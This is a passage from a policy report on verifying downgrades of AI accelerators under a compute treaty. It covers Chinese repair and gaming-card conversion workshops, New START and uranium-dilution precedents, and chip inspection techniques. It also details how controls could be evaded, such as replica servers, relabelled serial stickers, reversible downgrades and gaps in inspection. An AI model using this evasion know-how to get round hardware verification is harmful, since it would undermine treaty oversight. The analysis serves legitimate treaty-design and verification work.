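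## The repair industry and how fast downgrades could be undone

Undoing a physical downgrade on thousands of chips requires workshops, and how fast they work determines how much warning other governments would get. The best-documented workshops are in China, where Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted chips, so independent firms have taken over the work.

### Independent repair shops

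*In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, a July 2025 Reuters investigation carried by BNN Bloomberg, draws partly on interviews with two repair firms in Shenzhen. The firms said that about a dozen small companies repaired Nvidia accelerators, and that their own work was mostly on H100s. A co-owner of one firm had repaired gaming cards for 15 years before taking on AI chips in late 2024. Orders grew so quickly that the owners set up a separate company, which was soon repairing up to 500 AI chips a month for $1,400 to $2,800 each. The second firm had switched from renting out chips to repairing them earlier in 2025. It could repair up to 200 a month and charged about a tenth of a chip's original price.

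The larger firm advertises a test room with space for 256 servers, where staff simulate a customer's data centre to check repairs. With eight accelerators per server, a full room would hold 2,048 accelerators, the number DeepSeek used to train V3. A treaty would therefore have to require registration of large repair shops as well as data centres.

Both firms spoke anonymously about their own business, and Reuters gives no success rates. The services include testing, replacing broken parts, and finding and repairing faults in circuit boards and memory. It is unclear whether memory repair ever includes replacing an HBM stack. An Nvidia spokesperson called using restricted products without the company's support a "nonstarter", technically and economically. But Nvidia has reason to discourage the trade, and customers were evidently paying for repairs.

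Gamers Nexus, a YouTube channel that tests computer hardware, visited some of these shops. Its film *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes technicians who salvage valuable chips from the dead boards of banned products and modify cards by hand to carry more memory than Nvidia's own versions. One man considered unsoldering a processor and replacing the solder balls beneath it "no big deal". According to Law's summary of the film, *Gamers Nexus Investigation Reveals Sprawling AI GPU Black Market Operation In China* (2025), the salvaged chips included working RTX 5090 processors, and some shops sold parts stripped from gaming cards to AI startups and research labs. The film is better evidence of skill than a firm's description of itself, but it doesn't show how many chips the shops can process.

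### Gaming cards rebuilt for servers

The evidence on volume comes from a related trade, the rebuilding of gaming cards. A gaming card's processor is in its own package, with the memory chips around it on the circuit board, so a workshop can unsolder all of them and move them to another board without opening any package. Chinese factories do this because gaming cards are awkward in servers. According to Spider's Web's *Potajemne nagranie pokazuje, dlaczego zniknęły karty GeForce RTX 5090. Chciwa prowizorka* (2026), a standard RTX 5090 often takes up three or four slots and blows its heat into the case, whereas the rebuilt card takes up two and blows it out the back.

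In late 2023, Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* included photographs of RTX 4090 cards stacked on pallets to be dismantled and converted. A factory manager then told the Financial Times that one plant had taken apart more than 4,000 gaming cards in December, up from about 1,000 in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*. The main customers were public enterprises and small AI labs that had not stockpiled accelerators before the export rules tightened that October.

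By 2025 some of the work was automated. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* describes a video in which robotic arms remove the processors, machines place them on new boards and solder them, and cameras check the alignment. In October 2026 the Hong Kong hardware site HKEPC posted leaked videos of another large workshop. Spider's Web counted dozens of cards on the benches, from Asus, Gigabyte and PNY as well as Nvidia's own edition. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026) reports that Tom's Hardware estimated from the leaked footage that factories convert thousands of cards a day. However, Kicevski (2026) writes in *RTX 5090 Cards Are Being Rebuilt for AI Server Racks* that the videos do not establish how many cards the workshop handles.

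Some of the pictures in circulation may be fake. In September 2026, *RTX 5090s are going for as much as $9000* (Amir, 2026) reported that AI server builders were said to be buying the cards by the pallet, but warned that the photos behind the story might be AI-generated. The warning did not cover the October videos. There is good evidence that the conversions happen, since similar accounts go back three years and include one from a factory manager. The evidence for thousands a day is much weaker.

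The workshops also add memory. They have doubled the RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes to 48, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* reports that data centres with too much capacity were selling 48-gigabyte versions of the RTX 4090D, the Chinese model. TechSpot describes RTX 5080 cards upgraded from 16 gigabytes to 32, and suspects that the modifiers use custom tools and information that leaked when hackers broke into Nvidia in 2022. Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba* reports that a seller offered an RTX 5090 with 96 gigabytes instead of 32. That amount is plausible because Nvidia's own RTX Pro 6000 has as much, but the price, about a third below that of an unmodified card, is a reason to doubt the listing.

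These upgrades matter for a treaty because they are the reverse of a memory downgrade. If a converter unsoldered memory chips from gaming cards, workshops that already add memory to such cards for profit could restore it.

### Which downgrades the shops could undo

Fewer people can reverse changes made deeper inside the machine. The table sorts physical downgrades by where an owner would have to work to undo them.

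| Level | Downgrades at this level | What workshops have done | What reversal requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trays and cables | Removed switch trays, cable cartridges, network cards | Routine data-centre maintenance | The missing parts |
| Boards | Removed switch chips, ruined connectors, removed memory on gaming cards | Moved thousands of gaming processors a month to new boards | New boards or chips, and a soldering line |
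| Packages | Removed HBM stacks | Lifted HBM off smuggled packages, ruining many stacks | Replacement HBM and a packaging plant |
| Dies | Fuses, cut wires | Restored disabled memory on mining cards | A laboratory for each chip, or a chip factory to make new dies |

The Chinese shops are strongest at board-level repair. Each H100 in an eight-chip server sits on a small board that plugs into the server's baseboard. If a converter ruined the small board, the owner could lift off the package and solder it to a new one, much as the factories do with gaming processors. This would be harder than with gaming processors because the H100's package is larger and contains HBM stacks that would have to survive the heat, but a factory with a few hundred spare chips to practise on would probably learn to do it. Ruining boards is therefore a poor basis for a conversion treaty with China, unless the converter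 also damages something inside the package.

Package repairs are much less well documented, and nobody seems to have recorded a shop fitting new HBM to an old package and getting a working accelerator. But a government would not depend on repair shops, because it could order a packaging plant to do the work. The plant would then have less time to make new accelerators, which may be the better use of scarce HBM.

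The owners of the mining cards never had to rebuild a wire, so a change on the die belongs in the last row of the table only if no one can bypass it from the board or through firmware.

### How long a million chips would take

Twelve firms that each repaired 500 chips a month would repair 72,000 a year, so a million chips would take about 14 years. Assuming 500 per firm is generous, because one of the two firms that Reuters interviewed could repair only 200 a month. If the other ten also repaired 200 a month, the total would be 2,700 a month and a million chips would take 31 years.

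These figures describe private firms in mid-2025 that mostly served owners of smuggled hardware. A government planning to leave a treaty could spend far more. With a hundred times the capacity, it could repair 600,000 chips a month, or a million in about seven weeks.

The table also includes a middle case of twelve factories, each matching the 4,000 cards a month in the Financial Times report. The last column is for a country that has converted 900,000 chips, assuming that other governments need six months to notice and respond.

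| Assumed capacity | Chips per month | Time for 10,000 chips | Time for a million | Share of 900,000 restored in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm at 500, eleven at 200 | 2,700 | 16 weeks | 31 years | 2% |
| Twelve firms at 500 | 6,000 | 7 weeks | 14 years | 4% |
| Twelve factories at 4,000 | 48,000 | 6 days | 21 months | 32% |
| Twelve firms at 500, expanded a hundredfold | 600,000 | half a day | 7 weeks | all |

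The last column gives the share of converted chips that an owner could restore before others reacted, which was the quantity missing from the earlier formula for counting them. If each converted H100 keeps 15 percent of its ability, the 900,000 chips would count as about 166,000 H100-equivalents in the second row, 380,000 in the third and the full 900,000 in the fourth. Most of the uncertainty in the count therefore comes from how much workshop capacity a government could assemble.

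The fourteen-year figure covers far more chips than anyone would need to break the MIRI draft's training ban. Ten thousand H100s would be enough, and the repair shops of 2025 could have restored that many in seven weeks, if they could undo the downgrade at all.

A hundredfold expansion would take time. If a government raised capacity steadily from 6,000 to 600,000 chips a month over a year, its workshops would finish the millionth chip after about six months. A large country could probably find enough technicians. If each chip takes one technician a full working day, a firm that handles 500 a month needs about 24 technicians, and twelve such firms expanded a hundredfold would need about 29,000. The country could also afford the repairs. At the larger Shenzhen firm's prices, a million repairs would cost $1.4 billion to $2.8 billion, while a million H100s cost roughly $31 billion in 2025.

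The industry may have grown since Reuters counted it. Analysts claim that smugglers have brought up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI chips into China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs*. Reuters' sources said an Nvidia accelerator generally lasts two to five years before it needs a repair. Together these figures would imply 300,000 to 750,000 repairs a year, several times what twelve firms could do. This is only weak evidence of growth, because many of the smuggled chips are probably too new to have failed, the analysts may be wrong, and owners may scrap some broken chips.

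### Why a repair is not a reversal

A repair shop has to diagnose each chip because the faults differ. Chips downgraded by a treaty body have all been changed in the same way, and their owner has a record of the change, so a factory can skip diagnosis and repeat one procedure thousands of times. In this respect the gaming-card lines are a better model than the repair shops, and the third row of the table is probably more accurate than the second for board-level downgrades.

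Other differences make reversing a downgrade slower than ordinary repair. Ordinary faults come from wear and accidents, and some are as simple as a broken fan, whereas a converter would choose a change because it is hard to fix. Repair shops can also take spare parts from chips that are not worth repairing. If a treaty body has removed the same part from every chip, that part can't be salvaged, and a government would need a new supply however many technicians it had.

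So the capacity estimate applies to downgrades that workshops can already reverse with parts they can get. It underestimates how quickly removed trays could be replaced, since refitting a rack takes days and needs no specialists. Repair shops' capacity has almost no bearing on how quickly removed HBM could be replaced, which is limited by packaging plants, memory supply and the share of chips that survive.

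### What a government could prepare, and what others would see

Most of the delay in these estimates is preparation, which a government could complete before breaking the treaty. It could design replacement boards, stockpile connectors and switch chips, and train technicians on accelerators the treaty exempts from downgrading. The Chinese firms expanded quickly without state money. One started repairing AI chips in late 2024 and was repairing hundreds a month by July 2025, and the plant in the Financial Times report quadrupled its output in a month.

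Buying tools and hiring staff would be weak evidence that a country was preparing to reverse downgrades. Soldering stations, placement machines and X-ray equipment are ordinary purchases for an electronics industry, and people who rebuild gaming cards already have much of the training. Orders for parts would be stronger evidence, because few companies make NVSwitch chips or HBM, and an order for tens of thousands from a country with no matching new accelerators would need an explanation. Replacement boards fall in between, because any large board maker could produce them and describe them as boards for gaming cards.

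Testing is harder to hide, because restored chips have to run at full load before anyone can trust them in a cluster. If each chip spent a day in a server, a programme restoring 600,000 a month would need space to test about 20,000 at once, or ten rooms like the one in the Shenzhen firm's advertisement. Together, those rooms would draw around 20 megawatts. A programme restoring 10,000 chips over two months would test fewer than 200 at once, which could fit in an ordinary workshop.

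A government would also have to remove the chips from their declared sites or bring technicians to them. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 servers, and while those servers are disassembled they cannot do the work the treaty spared them for. If half the attempts ruined the chip, a government wanting 10,000 working H100s would have to open 20,000, then explain the 10,000 dead ones to inspectors or replace them with convincing substitutes.

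Ordinary repairs would provide good cover for all this. Converted chips also wear out, and if each needed a repair every two to five years, a million of them in constant use would need 200,000 to 500,000 repairs a year, several times the capacity of the 2025 industry. A treaty that keeps converted chips in service could therefore fund the workshops that could restore them.

Negotiators could forbid repairs and require owners to hand in failed converted chips for destruction. The stock would then shrink by perhaps a fifth to a half each year, losing much of the value that conversion was meant to save. Alternatively, they could allow repairs only in a few licensed shops with inspectors present, where each chip's serial number and condition would be recorded on arrival and departure. Inspectors could also track how often technicians fix each kind of damage there, which is close to the information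 they need to judge how reversible a downgrade is.

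## How arms-control treaties have checked conversions

Two agreements between the United States and Russia dealt with a similar problem, in which one country weakened part of its nuclear arsenal without destroying it and the other wanted proof. New START, signed in 2010, let each country convert missile launchers and bombers instead of scrapping them. The two governments argued about the results for years, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium into reactor fuel, finishing in 2013 without a comparable dispute over whether the dilution was genuine.

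### The conversion rules in New START

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers. A launcher could be a missile silo, a launch tube on a submarine or a heavy bomber. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the limit of 800 included empty launchers because negotiators wanted to stop either country from keeping launchers in reserve to suddenly exceed the treaty's limits.

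Under New START, a launcher counted toward the treaty's limits until its owner eliminated or converted it. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* calls these rules "far less demanding" than those of START, the earlier 1991 treaty. Under START, a country that wanted to remove a silo from the count had to excavate it to a depth of eight metres or blow it up to a depth of six. When it eliminated a mobile missile, it cut the launch canister into pieces while foreign inspectors watched, and the leader of the inspection team signed a report, according to the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists. New START also let a country fill a silo with gravel or devise its own method.

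Conversion meant making a launcher unable to use its missiles, or a bomber unable to use nuclear weapons. The owner had to do this in a way that let the other country "confirm the results", and had to demonstrate the procedure if the other country found it ambiguous. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2018), a research site run by the arms-control specialist Pavel Podvig, points out that the demonstration did not have to be convincing.

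The treaty's Protocol listed several procedures for submarine tubes, any one of which was enough. The owner could make the tube too small for a missile or remove parts needed for a launch. As Podvig understood it, the negotiators left the details loose partly because Russia had complained about the cost of the START procedures.

### Sealed tubes and rewired bombers

In 2014 the United States had 886 launchers, 86 over the treaty limit. The Moscow Times (2014) reported a plan to alter four launch tubes on each of 14 submarines, which would remove 56 launchers from the count. Converting 30 B-52H bombers accounted for the rest. Russia says 41 bombers were converted, and the difference may be aircraft in long-term storage.

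According to Podvig, the Navy removed the gas generators that push a Trident missile out of its tube, then bolted the tube covers shut. The Air Force made smaller changes to its bombers, which could still fly conventional missions. In a December 2018 letter to American lawmakers, described in TWZ's *Russia Says Its Own New Weapons Are Exempt* (2019), Russia said that technicians had removed a switch and a connection box used to enable nuclear weapons, put a plate where the switch had been, removed cable connectors and capped the loose wires.

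The treaty also required each country to make its converted bombers distinguishable from nuclear ones of the same type, and to base the two kinds separately unless both countries agreed otherwise. An American general told Air & Space Forces Magazine that each converted B-52H would carry a box visible from outside.

Russian inspectors had seen the first converted bomber by the end of 2015, and they examined altered tubes on one submarine, the USS *West Virginia*. In February 2018, when the limits took effect, the United States declared exactly 800 launchers, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia replied that it could not confirm the number. By its count, the United States was 101 over the limit, as TASS (2018) reported:

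56 submarine tubes + 41 bombers + 4 training silos = 101

The letter argued that the United States could quickly put the missing bomber parts back, and that Russia could hardly verify whether technicians had altered the other 40 aircraft. START had counted training launchers, but the United States now called the four silos "training silos" and left them out of its count because they could not launch a missile. Podvig mostly agreed with the American view but thought the United States should show why the silos no longer counted.

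The United States answered that New START did not require conversions to be irreversible, and that Russia could use its inspections to check that the launchers stayed converted. It also offered a cabinet-level written promise not to restore the bombers and a closer look at the steel plate sealing each tube. The letter called these offers a step in the right direction but asked for more. The U.S. State Department's *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023) said the two sides had since agreed on extra voluntary measures for the tubes. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023) still objected to excluding more than 100 weapons from the count.

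Podvig at first thought that Russia probably had a point, because a tube that can still hold a missile looks more like an empty launcher than a converted one, and empty launchers count towards the limit of 800. He suggested pouring concrete into the tubes. He softened this view after a reader pointed him to the Protocol, which allowed the removal of gas generators. The United States therefore seems to have had the better legal argument, but Russia was right that the conversions could be undone.

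The Air Force estimated that reversing the conversion of about 30 bombers would cost $4.5 million, or $150,000 each (Air Force Times, 2024). An official in the bomber programme called the work "relatively easy". A bill before Congress called for the work to start within a month of the treaty limits ending in 2026. The Air Force said it could meet that timetable, expected to finish by 2029 and thought it could probably do the work during scheduled maintenance. Adam Smith, a senior Democrat in Congress, objected to the expense, though even ten times the estimated cost per aircraft would be small for a strategic bomber. When New START expired, the Air Force said it could restore the whole fleet if the president ordered it, but the government had announced no plan to do so (TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*).

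### When the inspections stopped

The American answer to Russia depended on inspections. New START allowed each country 18 a year, and SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, cites a State Department count of 328 in total. The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2023) cited the unverified conversions as one reason for accusing the United States of a material breach.

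Russia probably suspended New START for political reasons rather than because of the disputed conversions. Bugos (2023), in *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*, quotes the analyst Andrey Baklitskiy, who called the suspension a political decision made because relations were bad. Russia also said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits, which suggests it did not regard the disputed launchers as an urgent danger. But the unsettled dispute gave Russia a legal argument for the suspension.

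A firmware cap or bandwidth limiter on a chip, like the B-52H conversion, is only as reliable as the inspections that accompany it, and either country can end those inspections.

### Diluting weapons uranium

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Reactor fuel usually contains 3 to 5 percent, and weapons uranium about 90 percent. In 1993, Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of uranium from dismantled warheads and sell the product to the United States as fuel. That was enough uranium for roughly 20,000 warheads.

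Russian plants cut the metal warhead parts into shavings, turned them into an oxide, purified it and converted it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride. They then mixed this gas in a pipe with a much larger flow of uranium enriched to only about 1.5 percent. The arithmetic for one kilogram is:

1 kg at 90% + 29.5 kg at 1.5% = 30.5 kg at 4.4%

American monitors could visit the four Russian sites up to 24 times a year in total. They used portable detectors to check that sealed containers held weapons-grade uranium, and they put tags and seals on containers between stages. From 1999 the United States also installed instruments where the gases met, to measure the flow and enrichment in the three pipes carrying the weapons uranium, the diluting uranium and the mixture. If a plant had fed in less enriched uranium and claimed credit for weapons material, the three sets of readings would not have matched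 the sum above. Russian monitors had corresponding rights at American plants to check that the fuel went to civilian use.

The Americans did not watch Russia dismantle the warheads, so they could not prove where the uranium came from. Russia also kept hundreds of tonnes of weapons uranium outside the agreement. Monitoring showed that 500 tonnes of weapons-grade material no longer existed in that form, but it did not cover the rest of the stockpile. Monitoring a chip conversion programme would likewise not account for undeclared chips.

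The two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so ordinary chemical processes can't remove the added uranium. To recover the weapons material, an owner would have to enrich the fuel again in a plant with many thousands of centrifuges. Splitting the 4.4 percent mixture back into its two original parts takes about 36 separative work units (a measure of enrichment effort) per kilogram of weapons uranium, compared with about 193 to make a kilogram from natural uranium. Recovering all 500 tonnes would take about 18 million units.

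Russia's enrichment plants can perform roughly 27 million separative work units a year, so they could in theory have reversed twenty years of dilution in about eight months. Dilution alone would have been a modest obstacle for Russia, though a very large one for a country without an enrichment industry. The agreement was much harder to reverse because Russia shipped the fuel to the United States, where power stations burned it. The last delivery arrived in December 2013, and over the life of the agreement the fuel supplied about a tenth of US electricity.

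### Which downgrades resemble which precedent

A converted bomber keeps its form and nearly all its parts, so its owner can restore it by refitting the missing ones. Diluting uranium changes the material itself, and the owner has to enrich every kilogram again to reverse it.

| Conversion | Use left to the owner | What undoing it takes | Closest chip downgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-52H without its nuclear switch | Conventional bombing | A few parts and some wiring | Removed switch trays or network cables |
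| Trident tube without its gas generators | None as a launcher | Gas generators and work on the submarine | Removed memory stacks |
| Diluted uranium | Reactor fuel | An enrichment plant | Fuses or cut wires that disconnect circuits inside the die |
| Silo blown up | None | A new silo | A crushed chip package |

Most of the practical ways to downgrade an existing chip fall in the first two rows. Removing memory stacks is considerably harder to reverse than the Trident conversion if inspectors destroy the stacks, because few factories make replacements and fitting them requires a packaging plant. The United States could presumably get replacement gas generators for Trident from its own suppliers.

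Changes inside the die are the closest equivalent to diluting enriched uranium, since an owner cannot undo them by ordering a part. But both governments could use physics to calculate the effort of re-enriching uranium before they signed. No such formula exists for restoring a chip, so negotiators would have to estimate the effort from trials. One clever workaround could make that estimate worthless, as happened with Nvidia's mining cards.

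### What the disputes turned on

Russia objected to the bombers and tubes after the United States had chosen its procedures. The treaty specified what a conversion had to achieve but left the method largely to each country, and it did not say whether a conversion had to be permanent. A chip treaty could avoid much of this with an annex for each chip model that lists the parts to remove, the damage to inflict and the evidence to keep. The annex would also have to specify how much a converted chip counts. New START removed converted launchers from the count entirely, so Russia counted each of the 101 disputed launchers in full and the United States did not count them at all. Partial counting based on the cost of reversing a conversion would give governments a number to negotiate.

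It also mattered how much of the work the other country saw. Under START, inspectors watched a mobile missile being cut up. In the uranium agreement, instruments eventually measured the gas as it flowed through the mixing pipes. For the B-52H, Russia saw one finished example and had to rely on later inspections for the rest. A treaty body could watch every chip conversion if owners brought their servers to a few sites. Ten lines, each converting 1,000 chips a day, would finish 900,000 chips in 90 days, and a small team at each line could check serial numbers and count the removed parts. Under New START, each missile had its own identifier in a shared database, usually its factory serial number, so a register of chips would follow an established practice.

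Inspectors also need a sign that they can check years later. The visible box and separate bases let observers notice a nuclear bomber in the wrong place. Chip owners could likewise keep converted and full-strength chips at separate sites, so that a single full-strength H100 among converted ones would be a violation. New START's rule was simpler when a country converted every bomber of one type, as the United States did with the B-1. If governments converted every H100, inspectors would not need to determine which ones were allowed to run at full strength.

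### Where the comparison with chips fails

A B-52H is almost 50 metres long, and satellites can photograph it on the runway. An H100 fits in a briefcase, looks the same after many of the possible downgrades, and exists in far larger numbers than any launcher. Russia's complaint concerned only 101 objects, all at known bases. If a million H100s were converted, restoring 1 percent of them, or ten thousand, would be enough to break the MIRI draft's training ban.

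Restoring a launcher also adds less capability than restoring a chip. A reopened tube needs a missile and warheads, and New START limited deployed warheads separately. Podvig thought the disputed tubes mattered little militarily, because the United States could add many warheads to its existing missiles anyway. A restored accelerator needs only a server, electricity and a network, all of which can be bought commercially.

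The uranium agreement is also more reassuring than a chip treaty is likely to be, because Russia no longer had the material. An owner who keeps a converted chip in its own data centre can try to restore it for as long as the chip lasts. To follow the uranium agreement more closely, governments would have to sell their converted chips to another country, which would then have to be trusted not to restore them.

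A slow-to-reverse conversion can constrain accelerators more than bombers, because accelerators become obsolete sooner. The Air Force expects to fly its B-52s into the 2050s, so a conversion that takes three years to reverse constrains them for only a small part of their service life. An accelerator is useful for only a few years, so a downgrade that took three years to undo would outlast most of the military or commercial reason for undoing it, provided that the treaty also controlled newer chips.

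## Inspecting chips physically

A treaty body can watch technicians downgrade the chips or examine the chips afterward. Watching takes more work at the start, but some changes are almost impossible to confirm any other way.

### Watching the conversion

Inspectors who watch a conversion must keep each chip in sight or under seal from the moment it arrives until it leaves. For an H100 that is to lose three memory stacks, the work might go like this:

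1. Inspectors check the chip's serial number against the register and photograph the package.
2. A technician switches the chip on to show that it works.
3. Technicians remove the stacks in front of inspectors and cameras.
4. Inspectors count the stacks and watch a machine crush them.
5. Inspectors seal the chip, photograph the seal and return the chip to its owner.

Without the second step, an owner could hand in dead accelerators, receive full credit for converting them and hide the same number of working ones.

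Harack and colleagues point out that armed forces may not want a rival to know where all their chips are. Inspecting chips at a conversion site helps protect that information, because inspectors learn that a chip exists and what happened to it, but not where it goes next.

Watching a downgrade is weaker evidence when the change is invisible. When a technician blows a fuse, the inspector sees only a typed command and a success message on a screen, and has to either trust the software or test the chip before and after.

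### Checking afterwards

Inspectors have to go into data centres to check chips that owners have converted themselves, or to find out whether a downgrade has lasted. They need the right to choose which chips to examine, switch off the servers and perhaps take some chips away. Ansari rates such visits as feasible now but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

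Custody is a problem here too, because a chip sent to a distant laboratory passes through many hands, and the chip that comes back may not be the one the laboratory examined. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes this as a gap between the time of check and the time of use. Inspectors would have to carry their samples themselves or seal them in joint custody.

If a full examination takes two hours of an inspector's time per chip, examining 900,000 converted chips would take about 1,000 inspectors a year, while a sample of 300 would take one inspector about four months. Harack and colleagues also consider frequent inspection of every chip infeasible. They propose that inspectors check all the hardware in a data centre once, recheck parts of it after maintenance or when a treaty member raises a concern, and otherwise examine random samples.

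### Why labels are not enough

Counting servers and reading serial numbers is the cheapest check, but it can fail if inspectors are shown replicas. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced an indictment in March 2026 over servers that prosecutors say went illegally to China. Fortune (2026) reports that the defendants allegedly set up thousands of replica servers in the warehouse where the buyer was supposed to keep the real ones.

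The dummy servers did not work, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Before US Commerce Department officials came to check the servers in December 2025, two of the people involved allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen the labels and serial-number stickers so they could move them. One of the two, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) puts the scheme at $2.5 billion and notes that another defendant, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, denies the charges.

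An inspector who opened a few boxes and switched the servers on would have exposed the dummies. Registers also need a mark that nobody can peel off. Harack and colleagues mention a simple one, glitter glue that inspectors apply and photograph. The flecks settle in a random pattern that is very hard to copy, so a later photograph shows whether the object is the same one.

### Looking inside a working chip

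The table lists the main tools. The times and prices are rough estimates for one H100-sized package, and the times don't include removing it from a server.

| Method | What it can confirm | What it can miss | Time | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading serial numbers | The declared number of labels | Dummies, moved labels, any change inside | Under a minute | Hundreds of dollars |
| Opening the cover | Missing trays, cards, cables or bridges; missing memory stacks once the heatsink is off | Dead or blank stacks; changes inside the die | Minutes to two hours | Ordinary tools |
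| X-ray and CT | Missing stacks, bad solder joints, broken wiring in the board or package | Fuses, fine wires in the die, firmware | Minutes for a flat image, hours for a 3D scan | Hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| Acoustic microscopy | Gaps and cracks under a stack or die | Anything electrical | Under an hour | Hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| Infrared imaging | The die's large blocks; scars from work on its back | Fuses and single logic gates | Minutes | Hundreds of dollars to about $1 million |
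| Electrical measurement | Contacts that lead nowhere or touch each other | Changes that leave the contacts intact | Minutes | Tens of thousands of dollars |
| Destructive imaging | Wiring and logic in the area imaged | Look-alike cells, changes to the silicon's chemistry | One to two days per square millimetre | Hundreds of thousands of dollars or more |

An inspector can verify most downgrades outside the package by opening the cover. For example, the inspector can see that a rack has no switch trays, although the owner could put them back after the visit.

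An X-ray is the best quick test for removed memory. Manufacturers sometimes put a blank piece of silicon in an unused memory position to keep the package level, and from above it can look like a real stack. An X-ray shows the difference because the blank lacks a real stack's vertical wires and solder bumps. CT combines X-ray images from many angles into a 3D picture. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) report in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* that commercial CT tools typically resolve details of 0.3 to 1 micrometre. The bumps are many times larger, so even a much blurrier scan of a whole package should show them.

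Acoustic microscopes send ultrasound into a part submerged in water and record the echoes. Sound reflects strongly from air, so the method is good at finding gaps or loose areas in the underfill (the resin around the solder joints). These flaws are likely in a package that somebody has heated, cleaned and refitted with new memory. They would justify a closer look but would not prove cheating, because ordinary packages develop gaps too.

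Wires inside the die are much harder to see. Fonseca and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology built a laboratory X-ray tool that resolved wires 160 nanometres wide. They first had to thin the chip, an old type, to six circuit layers with a total thickness of about 3.3 micrometres. Scanning about 1,200 cubic micrometres of it took just over 10 hours, though the image quality suggested that two hours would have been enough. One such machine would take about 2,500 years to scan the same thickness across an H100's 814 square millimetres, or 500 years at the faster speed. The finest wires in an H100 are also less than 20 nanometres wide, far too narrow for the tool.

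Synchrotrons, particle accelerators that produce very bright X-rays, can image finer detail. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography* (2023) describes a scan of a 16-nanometre chip at the Swiss Light Source, where earlier work had reached a resolution of 19 nanometres. Fonseca and colleagues cite one synchrotron result of 4 nanometres. But synchrotrons are few and each fills a building, so inspectors could use them for only a handful of samples.

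Infrared imaging is a cheaper way to examine the die. Silicon is transparent to wavelengths above about 1,100 nanometres, and many processors are mounted face down in their packages with the back of the silicon exposed for cooling. Huang removed the infrared filter from ordinary digital cameras, shone infrared lamps at the backs of mounted chips and photographed the circuits through the silicon. The pictures showed memory arrays and other large blocks but not individual logic gates. A commercial laser tool for similar work costs about $1 million.

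An inspector could use infrared images to check that a package contains the right die and to look for signs of laboratory work. Someone who cuts or rebuilds a wire in a mounted die usually has to dig through the silicon from the back, which would probably leave a visible pit. The only pits in a converted chip should be those the converter made.

A technician can also measure the resistance between contacts while the chip is off. If a converter has severed the wires that lead to the NVLink pins, those pins should read as open circuits. The test is fast, but it fails if the cut is deeper in the die, behind circuits that still connect to the pins.

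None of these methods can confirm a blown fuse. The fuse is tiny, and some chips use antifuses, which, as Petrie and Aarne explain, start out disconnected and connect permanently under high voltage. That connection is a conducting path a few nanometres wide through an insulating film, and even a laboratory that cuts the chip open may not find it. Even a clear picture of a blown fuse would not show whether firmware can override it, as it apparently could on Nvidia's mining cards. Firmware limits leave no physical trace, so inspectors can check them only by running programs on the chip.

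### Taking a sample apart

Laboratories can see much more if they are allowed to destroy the chip. Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested how well this works for finding hidden changes. One team took the design files of four real chips and altered each file in ten places, by adding small logic circuits (cells) or swapping one cell for another. The chips were unchanged, but the mismatches were the same as if a dishonest factory had altered them. A second team then had to find the differences between the chips and the files.

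The second team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope and used software to compare the pictures with the file. The table gives the results from Puschner and colleagues.

| Chip generation | Area checked (mm²) | Cells in that area | Planted changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
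| 90 nm | 2.09 | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 1.85 | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 1.05 | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 0.96 | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

In all, the researchers found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. All three misses were swapped cells on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest circuits. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. HGI's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, a release from the Ruhr University Bochum, where several of the researchers work, suggests that clean rooms, microscopes designed for chips and machine learning would improve the results.

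Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same pictures with a better matching method. It found every planted change on all four chips and raised fewer false alarms on three of them. But they also found pairs of cells that do opposite things and look the same, or almost the same, from the back. Such pairs were most common on the 28-nanometre chip. They used these pairs to design a backdoor for a small processor that this kind of inspection would not reveal. Sharper pictures alone may therefore not solve the problem.

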